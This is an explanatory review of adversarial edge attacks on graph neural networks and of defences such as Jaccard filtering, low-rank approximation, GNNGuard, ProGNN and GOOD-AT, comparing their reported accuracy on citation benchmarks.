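# Defending graph neural networks against adversarial changes: preprocessing, adversarial training and how defences are tested

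## How can a few changed edges mislead a graph neural network?

A graph consists of nodes and edges, which link pairs of nodes. In a social network the nodes are accounts and the edges are friendships, and in a citation network the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. Each node usually has features, a list of numbers that describes it, for example by recording which words occur in a paper's abstract. Node classification means predicting a class for every node, such as a paper's topic or whether an account is fraudulent, when only some nodes have labels. A graph neural network (GNN) does this by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours.

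Combining a node's features with those of its neighbours helps because of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. (A graph in which linked nodes mostly differ in class is heterophilic.) Papers mostly cite papers on the same topic, so an unlabelled paper's neighbours are good evidence of its topic. But relying on neighbours also gives attackers another way to change a prediction. A fraudster can leave an account's profile alone and change only its links. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), the first study of such attacks, noted that adversaries are common where people use these models: spammers add false information to social networks, and fraudsters manipulate online reviews. A fraudster might even hijack a few accounts to change the prediction for another account that the fraudster does not control.

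### The graph convolutional network

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), which has since become the usual undefended baseline. It works on the adjacency matrix $A$, a table of zeros and ones that records which pairs of nodes have an edge. One layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right), \qquad \tilde A = A + I.$$

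Row $i$ of $H^{(l)}$ holds the numbers that describe node $i$ at layer $l$, and $H^{(0)} = X$ holds the raw features. Adding the identity matrix $I$ links every node to itself, so the sum includes its own numbers as well as its neighbours'. The diagonal matrix $\tilde D$ holds each node's degree (its number of links, including the self-link). The two factors $\tilde D^{-1/2}$ divide what neighbour $j$ contributes to node $i$ by the square root of the product of their degrees. Training sets the weights $W^{(l)}$, and $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer computes something close to an average over each node and its neighbours, then applies the same learned transformation to every node.

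Kipf and Welling stacked two of these layers and turned the final scores into class probabilities, so a node's prediction depends on the features of all nodes within two steps of it. On Cora, a citation graph of 2,708 papers in seven classes, they trained the model with only 20 labelled papers per class. The formula handles a link added by an attacker in the same way as a genuine citation.

### A worked example

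In a simplified layer that only averages scores, each node has a score of +1 or −1 according to its class, and the model classifies a node by the sign of the mean over the node and its neighbours. A node that scores +1 and has three +1 neighbours has a mean of 4/4 = 1. If an attacker links it to −1 nodes one at a time, the fourth link brings the mean to zero, a tie, and the fifth makes it −1/9, which flips the predicted class.

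A +1 node with a single +1 neighbour starts from a sum of 2, and three added links to −1 nodes are enough to bring its mean to −1/5. A node with $d$ agreeing neighbours flips after $d + 2$ such insertions. Deleting a genuine link also lowers the sum by one, but the node has only $d$ of these links, and deleting them all cannot flip it because its own +1 remains. Insertions have no such limit, since almost every node in the graph is a possible new neighbour.

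Low-degree nodes are easier to attack because they have fewer original neighbours to outweigh. Similarity to those neighbours also matters. If one of the three original neighbours had been a −1 node, the sum would have started at 2 and three insertions would have been enough. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) identifies both kinds of vulnerable node, those with few links and those that are not very similar to their neighbours.

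Measurements on real models agree with the toy example. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, attacked GCNs on Cora by changing one edge per target node. Six optimised attacks each changed the model's prediction for 26% to 32% of the targets it had classified correctly. In their results for four undefended GNNs, the highest-degree nodes were misclassified only 5% to 28% of the time, while low-degree nodes remained vulnerable. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) reports the same pattern on Products, a graph whose nodes carry text.

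Zügner and colleagues compensated for degree by allowing $d + 2$ changes for a target of degree $d$, the same number as in the toy example. Even so, only 0.3% of targets with degrees 1 to 5 were still correctly classified, compared with 5% of those with degrees above 100. Ngo and colleagues conclude from this degree effect that published attack success rates probably overstate how fragile GNNs are on real networks, because the usual way of choosing targets under-represents well-connected nodes and average degrees in real networks are much higher than in Cora.

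### What the attacker may do

A threat model defines what the attacker can change, when, and with what knowledge. The main limit is the budget $\Delta$, the maximum number of edges the attacker may add or remove. If $A$ is the original adjacency matrix and $A'$ is the attacked one, then $\|A' - A\|_0 \le 2\Delta$, where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that differ. The factor of 2 is needed because each undirected edge occupies two entries.

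A local attack targets one chosen node, while a global attack targets all test nodes at once under a shared budget, which researchers usually set as a percentage of the graph's edges. Even a small percentage can allow many changes. Cora-ML, another version of the Cora citation graph, has 7,981 edges and an average degree of 5.68, so a 5% budget allows about 400 edge changes. (*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, by Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), gives 798, which matches counting each edge in both directions.) An attacker could replace a node's entire neighbourhood with a fraction of that budget. Gosch and colleagues therefore argue for also limiting the changes around each node.

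The timing of the attack matters just as much. In an evasion attack the defender has already trained the model on the clean graph, its parameters $\theta$ stay fixed, and the attacker looks for the graph that most increases the loss $\mathcal{L}$, a measure of how wrong the predictions are:

$$\max_{A'\,:\,\|A'-A\|_0 \le 2\Delta} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(A', X),\, y\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the GNN and $y$ the true classes. In a poisoning attack the change comes first and the defender trains on the result, so the parameters themselves depend on what the attacker did:

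$$\max_{A'\,:\,\|A'-A\|_0 \le 2\Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A', X),\, y\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(A', X),\, y\big).$$

This is a two-level problem. To judge a single candidate graph exactly, the attacker would have to train a whole model on it.

Whether poisoning or evasion is the realistic attack depends on when the test nodes join the graph. In transductive learning, the training graph already includes the test nodes, with their features and edges but not their labels. Cora and most other standard benchmarks work this way. In inductive learning, the test nodes are added after training. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) pairs poisoning with the transductive setting and evasion with the inductive one. This makes sense because an evasion attacker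 changes the graph after training, and it is hard to see when they could do so if the graph stays fixed. Many studies have nevertheless tested evasion on transductive benchmarks.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model, its parameters and the data. A grey-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the model, and so trains a substitute, called a surrogate, and attacks that instead. A black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the labels. A transfer attack is computed on one model and applied to another. Defenders study white-box attacks because they come closest to the worst case, though real adversaries will rarely have that much access.

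### How the standard attacks choose edges

The Cora-ML graph has 2,810 nodes, which gives an attacker nearly four million pairs to link or unlink. Even ten changes can be combined in far too many ways to search exhaustively, so every practical attack approximates the best set of changes.

Nettack, the local attack of Zügner and colleagues, simplifies the model by dropping the $\sigma$ between the two GCN layers. This leaves $\text{softmax}(\hat A^2 X W)$, where $\hat A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix from the layer formula and softmax turns scores into probabilities. For this linearised surrogate, a short update formula gives the exact effect of flipping any one edge on the target's scores. Nettack makes the most damaging flip, updates the graph and repeats until it has used up its budget, skipping flips that would noticeably distort the graph's degree distribution. It can alter node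 features by the same greedy procedure. On Cora-ML, the attack cut the share of targets that a GCN classified correctly from 90% to 1%, even though Zügner and colleagues retrained the GCN on the attacked graph. Linking targets to random nodes of other classes left 61% correct. An indirect attack, which could change only five of the target's neighbours and not the target itself, was much weaker than the direct attack and left 67% correct.

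Nettack avoids the two-level problem by keeping the surrogate's weights fixed while it searches. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) addresses the problem directly with a global poisoning attack, now known as Metattack. It trains a surrogate for 100 steps, then computes the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix by backpropagating through all the training steps. That gradient estimates how flipping each edge would change the model after training. The attack flips the edge with the highest score, retrains the surrogate and repeats. Since the attacker lacks the test labels, the strongest version uses the surrogate's predictions in their place.

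Metattack raised a GCN's error on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 24.5% by changing 5% of the edges. On Citeseer, another citation graph, it made the GCN less accurate than a simple classifier that ignored the edges. About 80% of the changes were insertions, and most of these joined nodes of different classes, as one would expect from homophily. But homophily can't be the whole explanation, because a baseline that used all the true labels to add random links between classes and remove random links within them reached only 18.0% error on Cora-ML. Zügner and Günnemann left open why the edges Metattack chose are so harmful.

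Metattack does its harm by spoiling the training. Weights trained on the clean graph lost little accuracy when applied to a heavily poisoned one (85% fell to 83%), while weights trained on the poisoned graph reached only 52% even on the clean graph. A graph that does severe damage as a poisoning attack may therefore do little as an evasion attack.

*Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) adapts projected gradient descent (PGD) to edges. The attack gives every possible flip a value between 0 and 1, treated as a probability, so that it can adjust all the flips together with ordinary gradient methods instead of choosing them one at a time. Each round moves the values in the direction that hurts the model most. If their total then exceeds the budget, the attack subtracts the same amount from each value and clips the results to the range from 0 to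 1, choosing the amount so that the clipped values add up to the budget. Finally, it draws several random sets of flips from these probabilities and keeps the most damaging set within the budget.

PGD has to store a value for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. PubMed, with 19,717 nodes, already needs around 20 GB. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) avoids this with PR-BCD (projected randomized block coordinate descent), which considers only a random block of possible edges at a time. After each round it keeps the flips that look promising and replaces the others with new random candidates. Its memory use therefore depends on the size of the block instead of the number of possible pairs. The attack stays about as strong, at least on small graphs. With a budget of 10% of edges on Cora-ML, PR-BCD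 lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, and PGD lowered it to 66.2%. On Products, which has 2.4 million nodes, changing roughly 2% of the edges pushed accuracy below 60%, about what a network without any edges achieves.

The loss that the attacker maximises also matters a lot. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, keeps rising as a wrong prediction becomes more confident, so a global attack that maximises it uses much of its budget on nodes whose predictions it has already flipped. Geisler and colleagues replaced it with losses that concentrate on nodes near the decision boundary, and found that this can double an attack's strength.

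Even these gradient-based attacks do less damage than is possible. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to one edge, but the attacker adds or removes whole edges, many at once, and two such flips together can have the opposite effect to each one alone. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) introduced an evasion attack that uses no gradients. It starts from random sets of flips, scores each set by the model's remaining accuracy, and recombines and mutates the best sets over many generations. It lowered accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack.

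### Where a defence can act

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by the part of the system they improve. Some improve the graph, for example by deleting links between dissimilar nodes before the GNN uses them. Some improve the training, most directly by training the model on attacked graphs. The rest change the architecture, usually so that suspicious neighbours count for less when a layer combines them. One of these is the Soft Median of Geisler and colleagues, which weights each neighbour by its closeness to the median of the neighbourhood, so an outlier has little effect on the result. Under the PR-BCD attack on Cora-ML, a model with this aggregation had 77.0% accuracy, compared with 64.5% for the GCN.

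That comparison needs some care because Geisler and colleagues computed the attack on the undefended GCN and then transferred it. Any attack gives only an upper bound on robustness. If one attack within the budget leaves 77% accuracy, the worst case is 77% or lower, and an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, may well reduce accuracy further. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no attack within the budget can change a given prediction.

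## How do fixed rules remove suspicious edges?

The simplest way to repair an attacked graph is to define in advance what a false edge looks like, then delete or weaken every edge that fits. These definitions came from studying early attacks. *DeepRobust* (2020), a software library of attacks and defences, includes two preprocessing defences of this kind. The first relies on the finding that attackers mostly add edges and tend to connect dissimilar nodes. The second relies on the finding that Nettack mainly changes the small singular values of the adjacency matrix, which correspond to the patterns that contribute least to it.

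### Deleting links between papers that share no words

*Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examined four local attacks: Nettack, two gradient methods borrowed from work on images (FGSM and JSMA), and the paper's own IG-JSMA, which averages the gradient over the whole path from "no edge" to "edge". All four tended to add edges rather than remove them. Changing only the features generally failed to flip a prediction, because altering one word shifts one feature, while a new neighbour shifts all of them. In one case on Cora-ML, Nettack could change both the words and the links of a paper with three neighbours. It changed no words, cut a link to a similar paper, and added links to two papers that had no words in common with the target.

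Their first idea for a defence was to let training adjust the weight of every edge. After a Nettack attack on one Cora-ML paper, an ordinary GCN gave the wrong class with 99.8% confidence. With trainable edge weights, the GCN gave the right class with 91.2% confidence. Training had put low weights on most of the edges whose endpoints shared no words, and the attack had added all of those edges. Wu and colleagues therefore skipped the learning and simply deleted such edges before training. Later papers call the result Jaccard-GCN, after the similarity measure it uses:

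$$J_{u,v} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01} + M_{10} + M_{11}}.$$

Here $M_{11}$ counts the words that both papers contain, while $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ count the words that only one of them contains. If two linked papers have four words each and share two, then $M_{11} = M_{01} = M_{10} = 2$, and the similarity is 2/6, or about 0.33. The defence deletes an edge when $J_{u,v} \le \varepsilon$. Wu and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 0$, so this edge stays, and the defence deletes only edges between papers that share no words.

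A higher threshold would catch more false edges, but it would soon delete real ones too. The similar neighbour that Nettack cut off in the Cora-ML case had a similarity of only 0.113 to the target, so a threshold of 0.12 would have deleted that genuine link. But with the threshold at zero, an attacker can get past the rule by choosing new neighbours that share a single word with the target.

Wu and colleagues tested the rule on 40 target nodes per graph and retrained the GCN after each attack. On Cora-ML, the undefended GCN classified at most one of the 40 correctly. With the rule, it classified 24 correctly under Nettack, 25 under FGSM, 30 under IG-JSMA and 31 under JSMA. On Citeseer, the rule raised the count from one or two to between 31 and 33. Accuracy on unattacked graphs barely changed, going from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer. The rule added less than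 eight seconds to training.

Wu and colleagues concluded that the defence does not depend on the attack. This conclusion seems too strong, since they computed the attacks without the filter in place. Their results show that four attacks on an undefended GCN choose similar edges, but provide little evidence of how well the filter would work against an attacker who knows the rule.

The rule also works only if nodes have features and genuine neighbours usually share some of them. Polblogs, a graph of links between political blogs, has no features, so Wu and colleagues could attack it but not defend it this way. Jaccard similarity suits only features that are either present or absent, so for continuous features Mujkanovic and colleagues used cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two feature lists) in the same rule.

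Feature similarity is also only a stand-in for what the defender cares about, which is whether two nodes share a class. Even in clean graphs, many links join nodes of different classes, about 20% in Cora-ML and 26% in Citeseer by Mujkanovic and colleagues' count. The filter may do so little harm on clean graphs partly because some of the genuine links it deletes were unhelpful anyway.

### Keeping only the strongest patterns in the graph

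The second defence works on the whole adjacency matrix and ignores node features. Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, reasoned that Nettack affects only a few nodes, so its effect should be small compared with the regular structure of the graph. When they compared singular values before and after attacks, the largest had barely changed, and the differences were mostly among the small ones.

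Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

$$A = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad A_r = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each pattern is a table made by multiplying every number in one list, $u_i$, by every number in another, $v_i$, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ sets its strength. The patterns are ordered from strongest to weakest. Keeping the first $r$ gives $A_r$, the closest matrix to $A$ that $r$ patterns can produce. SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with this low-rank approximation and trains an ordinary GCN on it.

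Suppose that six nodes form two triangles, one per class, and that each node also has a self-link to keep the numbers simple. This matrix has only two non-zero singular values, both equal to 3, so two patterns reproduce it exactly. An attacker now links node 3 in the first triangle to node 4 in the second. The singular values become 3.41, 2.73, 0.73, 0.59, 0 and 0, and the first two patterns give

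$$A_2 \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.97 & 0.97 & 1.00 & 0.21 & -0.11 & -0.11\\ 0.97 & 0.97 & 1.00 & 0.21 & -0.11 & -0.11\\ 1.00 & 1.00 & 1.14 & 0.56 & 0.21 & 0.21\\ 0.21 & 0.21 & 0.56 & 1.14 & 1.00 & 1.00\\ -0.11 & -0.11 & 0.21 & 1.00 & 0.97 & 0.97\\ -0.11 & -0.11 & 0.21 & 1.00 & 0.97 & 0.97 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The weight of the false edge has dropped from 1 to about 0.56, while the genuine links have stayed close to 1. But four pairs of nodes that had no link now have a weight of 0.21, and four others have a weight of −0.11. The weights in row 4 that connect node 4 to the wrong triangle still add up to 0.98, compared with 1 before, so the approximation has mostly spread the false edge's weight over its neighbourhood. With two fully linked groups of ten nodes, the false edge's weight would fall further, to about 0.19, but the total would still be close to 1.

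Entezari and colleagues also gave a way to choose $r$. If an attack makes $n$ changes and all of them touch the target, the largest singular value of the change is $\sqrt{n}$. With Nettack's usual budget of $d + 2$ changes for a target of degree $d$, this value is $\sqrt{d+2}$. They argued that the approximation discards the attack if this value is below $\sigma_r$, so only targets with degrees above $\sigma_r^2 - 2$ remain at risk. For $r = 10$, they estimated that fewer than 0.4% of nodes in each of their three graphs had degrees of at least $\sigma_r^2$.

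The triangle example shows that this argument overstates how well the defence works. The false edge on its own has a singular value of 1, well below the cut-off of 2.73, yet more than half of its weight remains, because the patterns of an attacked graph are not simply the clean graph's patterns plus the attack's.

The defence still did well in experiments with direct Nettack attacks on both edges and features, where it approximated both matrices with ten patterns. It raised the share of targets classified correctly from 2% to 64% on Citeseer, from 1% to 59% on Cora-ML and from 9% to 62% on Polblogs. When there was no attack, it lowered the share more than the Jaccard filter did, from 83% to 80% on Citeseer, from 82% to 76% on Cora-ML and from 90% to 84% on Polblogs. This loss is not surprising, since ten patterns cannot describe all the genuine local structure of a graph with thousands of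 nodes.

Entezari and colleagues also tried to break their own defence. They modified Nettack so that its changes affected the large singular values, and the defended GCN then classified only 31% to 38% of targets correctly. They gave this result little weight because the modified attack changed the degrees of the best-connected nodes enough for a statistical test to detect. When they restricted the attack to changes that would pass the test, it affected the small singular values again.

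Mujkanovic and colleagues later weakened this reply by finding that effective attacks may change the large singular values even when the target is an ordinary GCN. They also noted that it is unclear how a defender could use such changes without knowing the clean graph.

Low-rank approximations also need a lot of memory for large graphs. *GARNET* (2022), a later graph-repair method, points out that they turn a sparse graph into a dense one, with a weight for practically every pair of nodes. The arXiv citation graph that many researchers use as a larger benchmark has about 169,000 nodes, so its full table of weights would have over 28 billion entries and take up more than 110 GB at four bytes each.

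*GARNET* also criticises earlier defences for assuming homophily, explicitly or implicitly. This criticism clearly applies to the Jaccard rule, but less obviously to SVD, which needs only a graph that a few strong patterns describe well. For example, a graph with two classes, where every node is linked to all the nodes in the other class and none in its own, is completely heterophilic, but two patterns reproduce it exactly.

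### Filtering inside every layer

Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, returned to comparing nodes, but moved the comparison inside the network. Before each layer $k$, their method computes the cosine similarity between the current representations of the two endpoints of every edge:

$$s_{uv}^{k} = \frac{h_u^k \cdot h_v^k}{\|h_u^k\|\,\|h_v^k\|}.$$

It then converts the similarities around each node into weights, so that similar neighbours count for more, and prunes the edges that look most suspicious. In the paper, a small learned function selects the edges to prune. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, the published code instead turns off the learned pruning and removes every edge with a similarity below 0.1.

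For example, a node might have three neighbours with similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.05. The 0.1 cut-off removes the third. The paper's weighting formula then gives the node itself a weight of 1/3 and divides the other 2/3 between the remaining neighbours in proportion to their similarity, which comes to 0.38 and 0.29. (The code adds a further transformation that makes these weights more equal.)

Pruning many edges at once can make training unstable, so each layer also keeps part of the previous layer's weights:

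$$\omega_{uv}^{k} = \beta\,\omega_{uv}^{k-1} + (1-\beta)\,\hat\alpha_{uv}^{k}.$$

Here $\hat\alpha_{uv}^k$ is the new weight after pruning, and the learned parameter $\beta$ is the share of the previous layer's weight to keep. GNNGuard's extra computation grows in proportion to the number of edges, and it avoids the dense matrix that SVD produces.

GNNGuard is a borderline case of preprocessing. In the first layer the representations are just the raw features, so the filter does much the same job as Jaccard-GCN with a different similarity measure, and a defender could run that step once and save the result. In later layers the similarities depend on the network's trained weights and on what each node has already received from its neighbours. There is then no single repaired graph that one could pass to another model. Mujkanovic and colleagues accordingly class GNNGuard as a change to the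 architecture. It belongs with the fixed rules here because it rests on the same assumption, that genuine neighbours resemble each other. Comparing learned representations could help when two papers on the same topic use different words, though an attack may also have distorted those representations by then. (Zhang and Zitnik also designed a variant for heterophilic graphs that compares the nodes' structural roles.)

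The GNNGuard experiments used poisoning attacks. In the main test, Nettack could change as many edges as the target had neighbours. On Cora, the undefended GCN classified 25.0% of targets correctly, compared with 47.5% for SVD-GCN, 52.5% for Jaccard-GCN and 70.5% for a GCN with GNNGuard. On Citeseer, the order of the two older defences reversed, with 61.5% for SVD-GCN and 43.5% for Jaccard-GCN, while GNNGuard reached 72.0%.

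GNNGuard helped much more against Metattack on Cora when the attack changed more edges. It raised accuracy from 77.1% to 77.6% with 5% of edges changed, and from 53.1% to 72.9% with 25% changed.

GNNGuard did not restore accuracy on the arXiv graph to the level without an attack, although Zhang and Zitnik wrote that it restores performance to about that level. The defended GCN classified 42.5% of targets correctly, compared with 66.7% without an attack. On Citeseer, the defence raised accuracy from 17.5% to 72.0%, compared with 72.1% without an attack, but this may not be a full recovery. The targets were nodes that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so their accuracy without an attack should have been close to 100%. The figures without an attack look like averages over ordinary test nodes.

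Most of the benefit seems to come from pruning. On the arXiv graph under Nettack, a GCN reached 35.0% without pruning, 40.5% without the memory between layers and 42.5% with both.

### Comparing what the texts mean

Word counts are a crude way to compare papers, because two abstracts about the same problem may share few words and two unrelated ones may share several common words. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, kept the similarity threshold but replaced the word counts with embeddings from language models. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The defence computes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each edge's endpoints, deletes every edge below a threshold, and trains the GNN on what remains.

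The table gives their results for a GCN with embeddings from TAPE. In TAPE, GPT-3.5 explains each text, and a smaller language model turns the text and explanations into an embedding. DICE is a simple attack that removes edges within classes and adds edges between classes. Metattack changed 20% of the edges and DICE changed 40%, which are both large budgets.

| Accuracy (%) | No attack | Metattack | Metattack, filtered | DICE | DICE, filtered |
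|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.7 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 70.8 | 71.7 |
| PubMed | 93.1 | 84.9 | 94.2 | 85.7 | 94.2 |
| Products (sample) | 85.9 | 84.3 | 86.3 | 81.0 | 84.9 |
| Tape-arxiv23 (sample) | 74.5 | 71.3 | 74.9 | 67.1 | 74.7 |

On PubMed and Tape-arxiv23, a set of computer science papers from 2023 onwards, the filter raised accuracy by more than the attack had lowered it. On Cora it barely changed accuracy. Embeddings from E5-Large, a smaller language model, did slightly better there, with accuracy under Metattack rising from 80.6% to 81.7%.

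The embeddings also help before the filter removes any edges, because the GCN uses them as its node features. Under the same Metattack budget on PubMed, a GCN had 74.1% accuracy with conventional word features and 84.9% with TAPE embeddings. Ma and colleagues report that two earlier defences, RGCN and SimpGCN, gave inconsistent results across the four graphs, but those defences started from the weaker word features, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

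Filtered accuracy on PubMed was the same 94.2% under both attacks and under a third, PGA, which concentrates its changes on vulnerable nodes. The filter may have caught nearly all the harmful edges each time, or the embeddings may be good enough on this graph that the edges hardly matter. Testing a classifier that uses the embeddings without any graph would help to distinguish between these explanations.

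The attacker in these tests had only grey-box knowledge and did not design the attack around the filter. The defence also depends on nodes having informative text and on a well-chosen threshold. Ma and colleagues found that graphs with higher homophily typically need a lower threshold. This makes the threshold harder to choose for a defender who has only the poisoned graph, because adding links between classes lowers the measured homophily.

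## Can a model learn to repair an attacked graph?

Each fixed rule has a number that someone must choose, such as a similarity threshold or how many singular values to keep. A learned defence sets such numbers by training, which requires a signal of which repairs are good. Mujkanovic and colleagues call a graph repair supervised when this signal comes from the classification loss. If weakening an edge helps the GNN predict the known labels, the edge was probably harmful. Alternatively, the defender can attack a clean graph, record which edges the attack added, and train a second model to tell them from the genuine ones.

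### Learning the graph together with the classifier

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, used the classification loss. They first compared graphs before and after Metattack. The attack raised the rank of the adjacency matrix (the number of patterns needed to reproduce it exactly), and deleting the false edges lowered the rank faster than deleting genuine ones. As Wu and colleagues had found with other attacks, the false edges also tended to join dissimilar nodes. Their method, ProGNN, turns these observations into penalties. It replaces the attacked adjacency matrix $A'$ with a learned matrix $S$ of edge weights, and trains $S$ and the GNN's parameters $\theta$ together:

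$$\min_{S,\,\theta}\; \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GNN}}(\theta, S, X, y_L) + \|A' - S\|_F^2 + \alpha\|S\|_1 + \beta\|S\|_* + \lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^{\top}\hat L X).$$

The first term is the classification loss on the labelled nodes, $y_L$. The second adds up the squared differences between $S$ and the given graph, so that the repair does not stray too far. $\|S\|_1$ is the sum of all edge weights, and penalising it keeps the graph sparse. $\|S\|_*$, called the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values, and penalising it keeps the rank low. The last term, in which $\hat L$ is a matrix computed from $S$ (its normalised Laplacian), equals

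$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\left\|\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|^2,$$

where $x_i$ and $d_i$ are the features and degree of node $i$. It makes a link expensive when its endpoints have different features. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set the balance, so ProGNN still leaves some numbers for a person to tune.

Training starts from $S = A'$ and repeats the following round:

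1. Take a gradient step on $S$ for the classification, closeness and feature terms.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of $S$, subtract a small constant from every singular value, set any that fall below zero to zero, and rebuild the matrix.
3. Move every entry of $S$ towards zero by another small constant, stopping at zero.
4. Average $S$ with its transpose to make it symmetric, and clip its entries to the range from 0 to 1.
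5. Hold $S$ fixed and take a few ordinary training steps on the GNN.

The two triangles from the SVD example show what steps 2 and 3 do. With the false link in place, the non-zero singular values were 3.41, 2.73, 0.73 and 0.59. Step 2 subtracts 0.6 from each (far more than one real training step would), leaving 2.81, 2.13 and 0.13, and the fourth becomes zero. In the rebuilt matrix, the false link has a weight of 0.53 and the genuine links have weights between 0.77 and 0.82, with stray weights of 0.17 and −0.06 between nodes that had no link. Step 3, which has no equivalent in SVD-GCN, moves every entry 0.2 closer to zero. This removes the stray weights and leaves the false link at 0.33 and the genuine links at 0.57 to 0.62.

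In 2020, Jin and colleagues tested ProGNN against attacks computed without knowledge of it. The table shows accuracy after Metattack changed 25% of the edges. The "no graph" column gives the accuracy of a network that ignores all edges and uses only the features.

| Accuracy (%) | GCN | SVD-GCN | Jaccard-GCN | No graph | ProGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 47.5 | 52.1 | 60.8 | 62.1 | 69.7 |
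| Citeseer | 56.9 | 57.2 | 59.9 | 63.8 | 69.0 |
| PubMed | 75.5 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 84.1 | 86.8 |

At this budget, discarding the graph would have worked better than repairing it with either fixed rule. ProGNN was the only defence in the comparison that still benefited from the edges. With 5% of edges changed on Cora, it reached 82.3% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for the GCN and 79.1% for Jaccard-GCN. On the clean graph, it was only slightly less accurate than the GCN (83.0% against 83.5%).

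It is less clear how much of this comes from the classification loss. Jin and colleagues also built a two-stage version, which first repairs the graph using only the penalties and then trains a GNN on the result. With 5% of edges changed on Cora, it reached 73.7%, worse than no defence. With 25% changed, it reached 70.6%, slightly better than joint training. When they used each term alone, the classification term helped under small attacks and became less useful as the attacks grew, while the low-rank term did best. This is probably because a GNN can fit a small set of training labels even on a badly poisoned graph, so a low training loss is weak evidence that the graph is clean. In a two-layer GCN, the loss also depends only on links within about two steps of a labelled node, so the penalties alone determine how the other links are repaired.

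The singular value decomposition in step 2 limits ProGNN to small graphs. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of nodes, and ProGNN repeats it in every round, whereas SVD-GCN needs it once. The version of Cora in these tests has 2,485 nodes. By the same scaling, one decomposition of the arXiv graph would take over 300,000 times as long. Like SVD-GCN, ProGNN has to store a weight for every pair of nodes. *β-GNN* (2025), which proposes a defence that needs less computation, reports that ProGNN took almost two days to train on Squirrel, a graph of linked Wikipedia pages. It describes methods with cubic running time as impractical above 10,000 nodes. That limit can't be exact, since Jin and colleagues ran ProGNN on PubMed, which has nearly twice as many.

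Joint training also produces no repair model that the defender can reuse. If the attack comes after training, ProGNN has to learn a new $S$ and retrain the classifier along with it. For this reason, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) left ProGNN out of the evasion tests in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*.

### Training detectors on attacked edges

Li and colleagues' own method, GOOD-AT, learns a repair that the defender can apply to later graphs. It treats false edges as "out of distribution", meaning unlike the model's usual data. The defender trains an ordinary two-layer GCN on the clean graph, freezes it, and then runs a PGD attack against it. The edges that the attack adds serve as examples of bad edges, and the original edges as examples of good ones.

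A small two-layer network, the detector, learns to separate the two. For each edge, it receives the GCN's outputs for both endpoints, computed on the attacked graph, and both nodes' raw features, because the attack may have distorted the outputs. Since PGD draws its final edges at random, each run produces a different attacked graph, and GOOD-AT trains a separate detector on each. At test time, it deletes an edge if any detector scores it above a threshold. The frozen GCN then classifies the nodes on the remaining graph.

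Deleting an edge on a single detector's vote catches more false edges but also removes more genuine ones. If 20 detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine edges, independently of one another, they would delete 18% of them in total. This did no visible harm in Li and colleagues' experiments. Going from 5 detectors to 20 raised accuracy from 84.5% to 85.3% on clean Cora, and from 73.4% to 76.8% when PGD changed 15% of the edges. Using more than 20 brought no further gain.

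In a transductive test, the detectors train on the genuine edges of the test nodes and could memorise them, so Li and colleagues also ran an inductive test. With 10% of edges changed, GOOD-AT reached 76.0% on Cora, compared with 70.3% for Jaccard-GCN and 59.3% for the GCN. It also led on Citeseer, with 69.2% against 59.8% and 49.8% for the other two, so memorisation does not explain the result.

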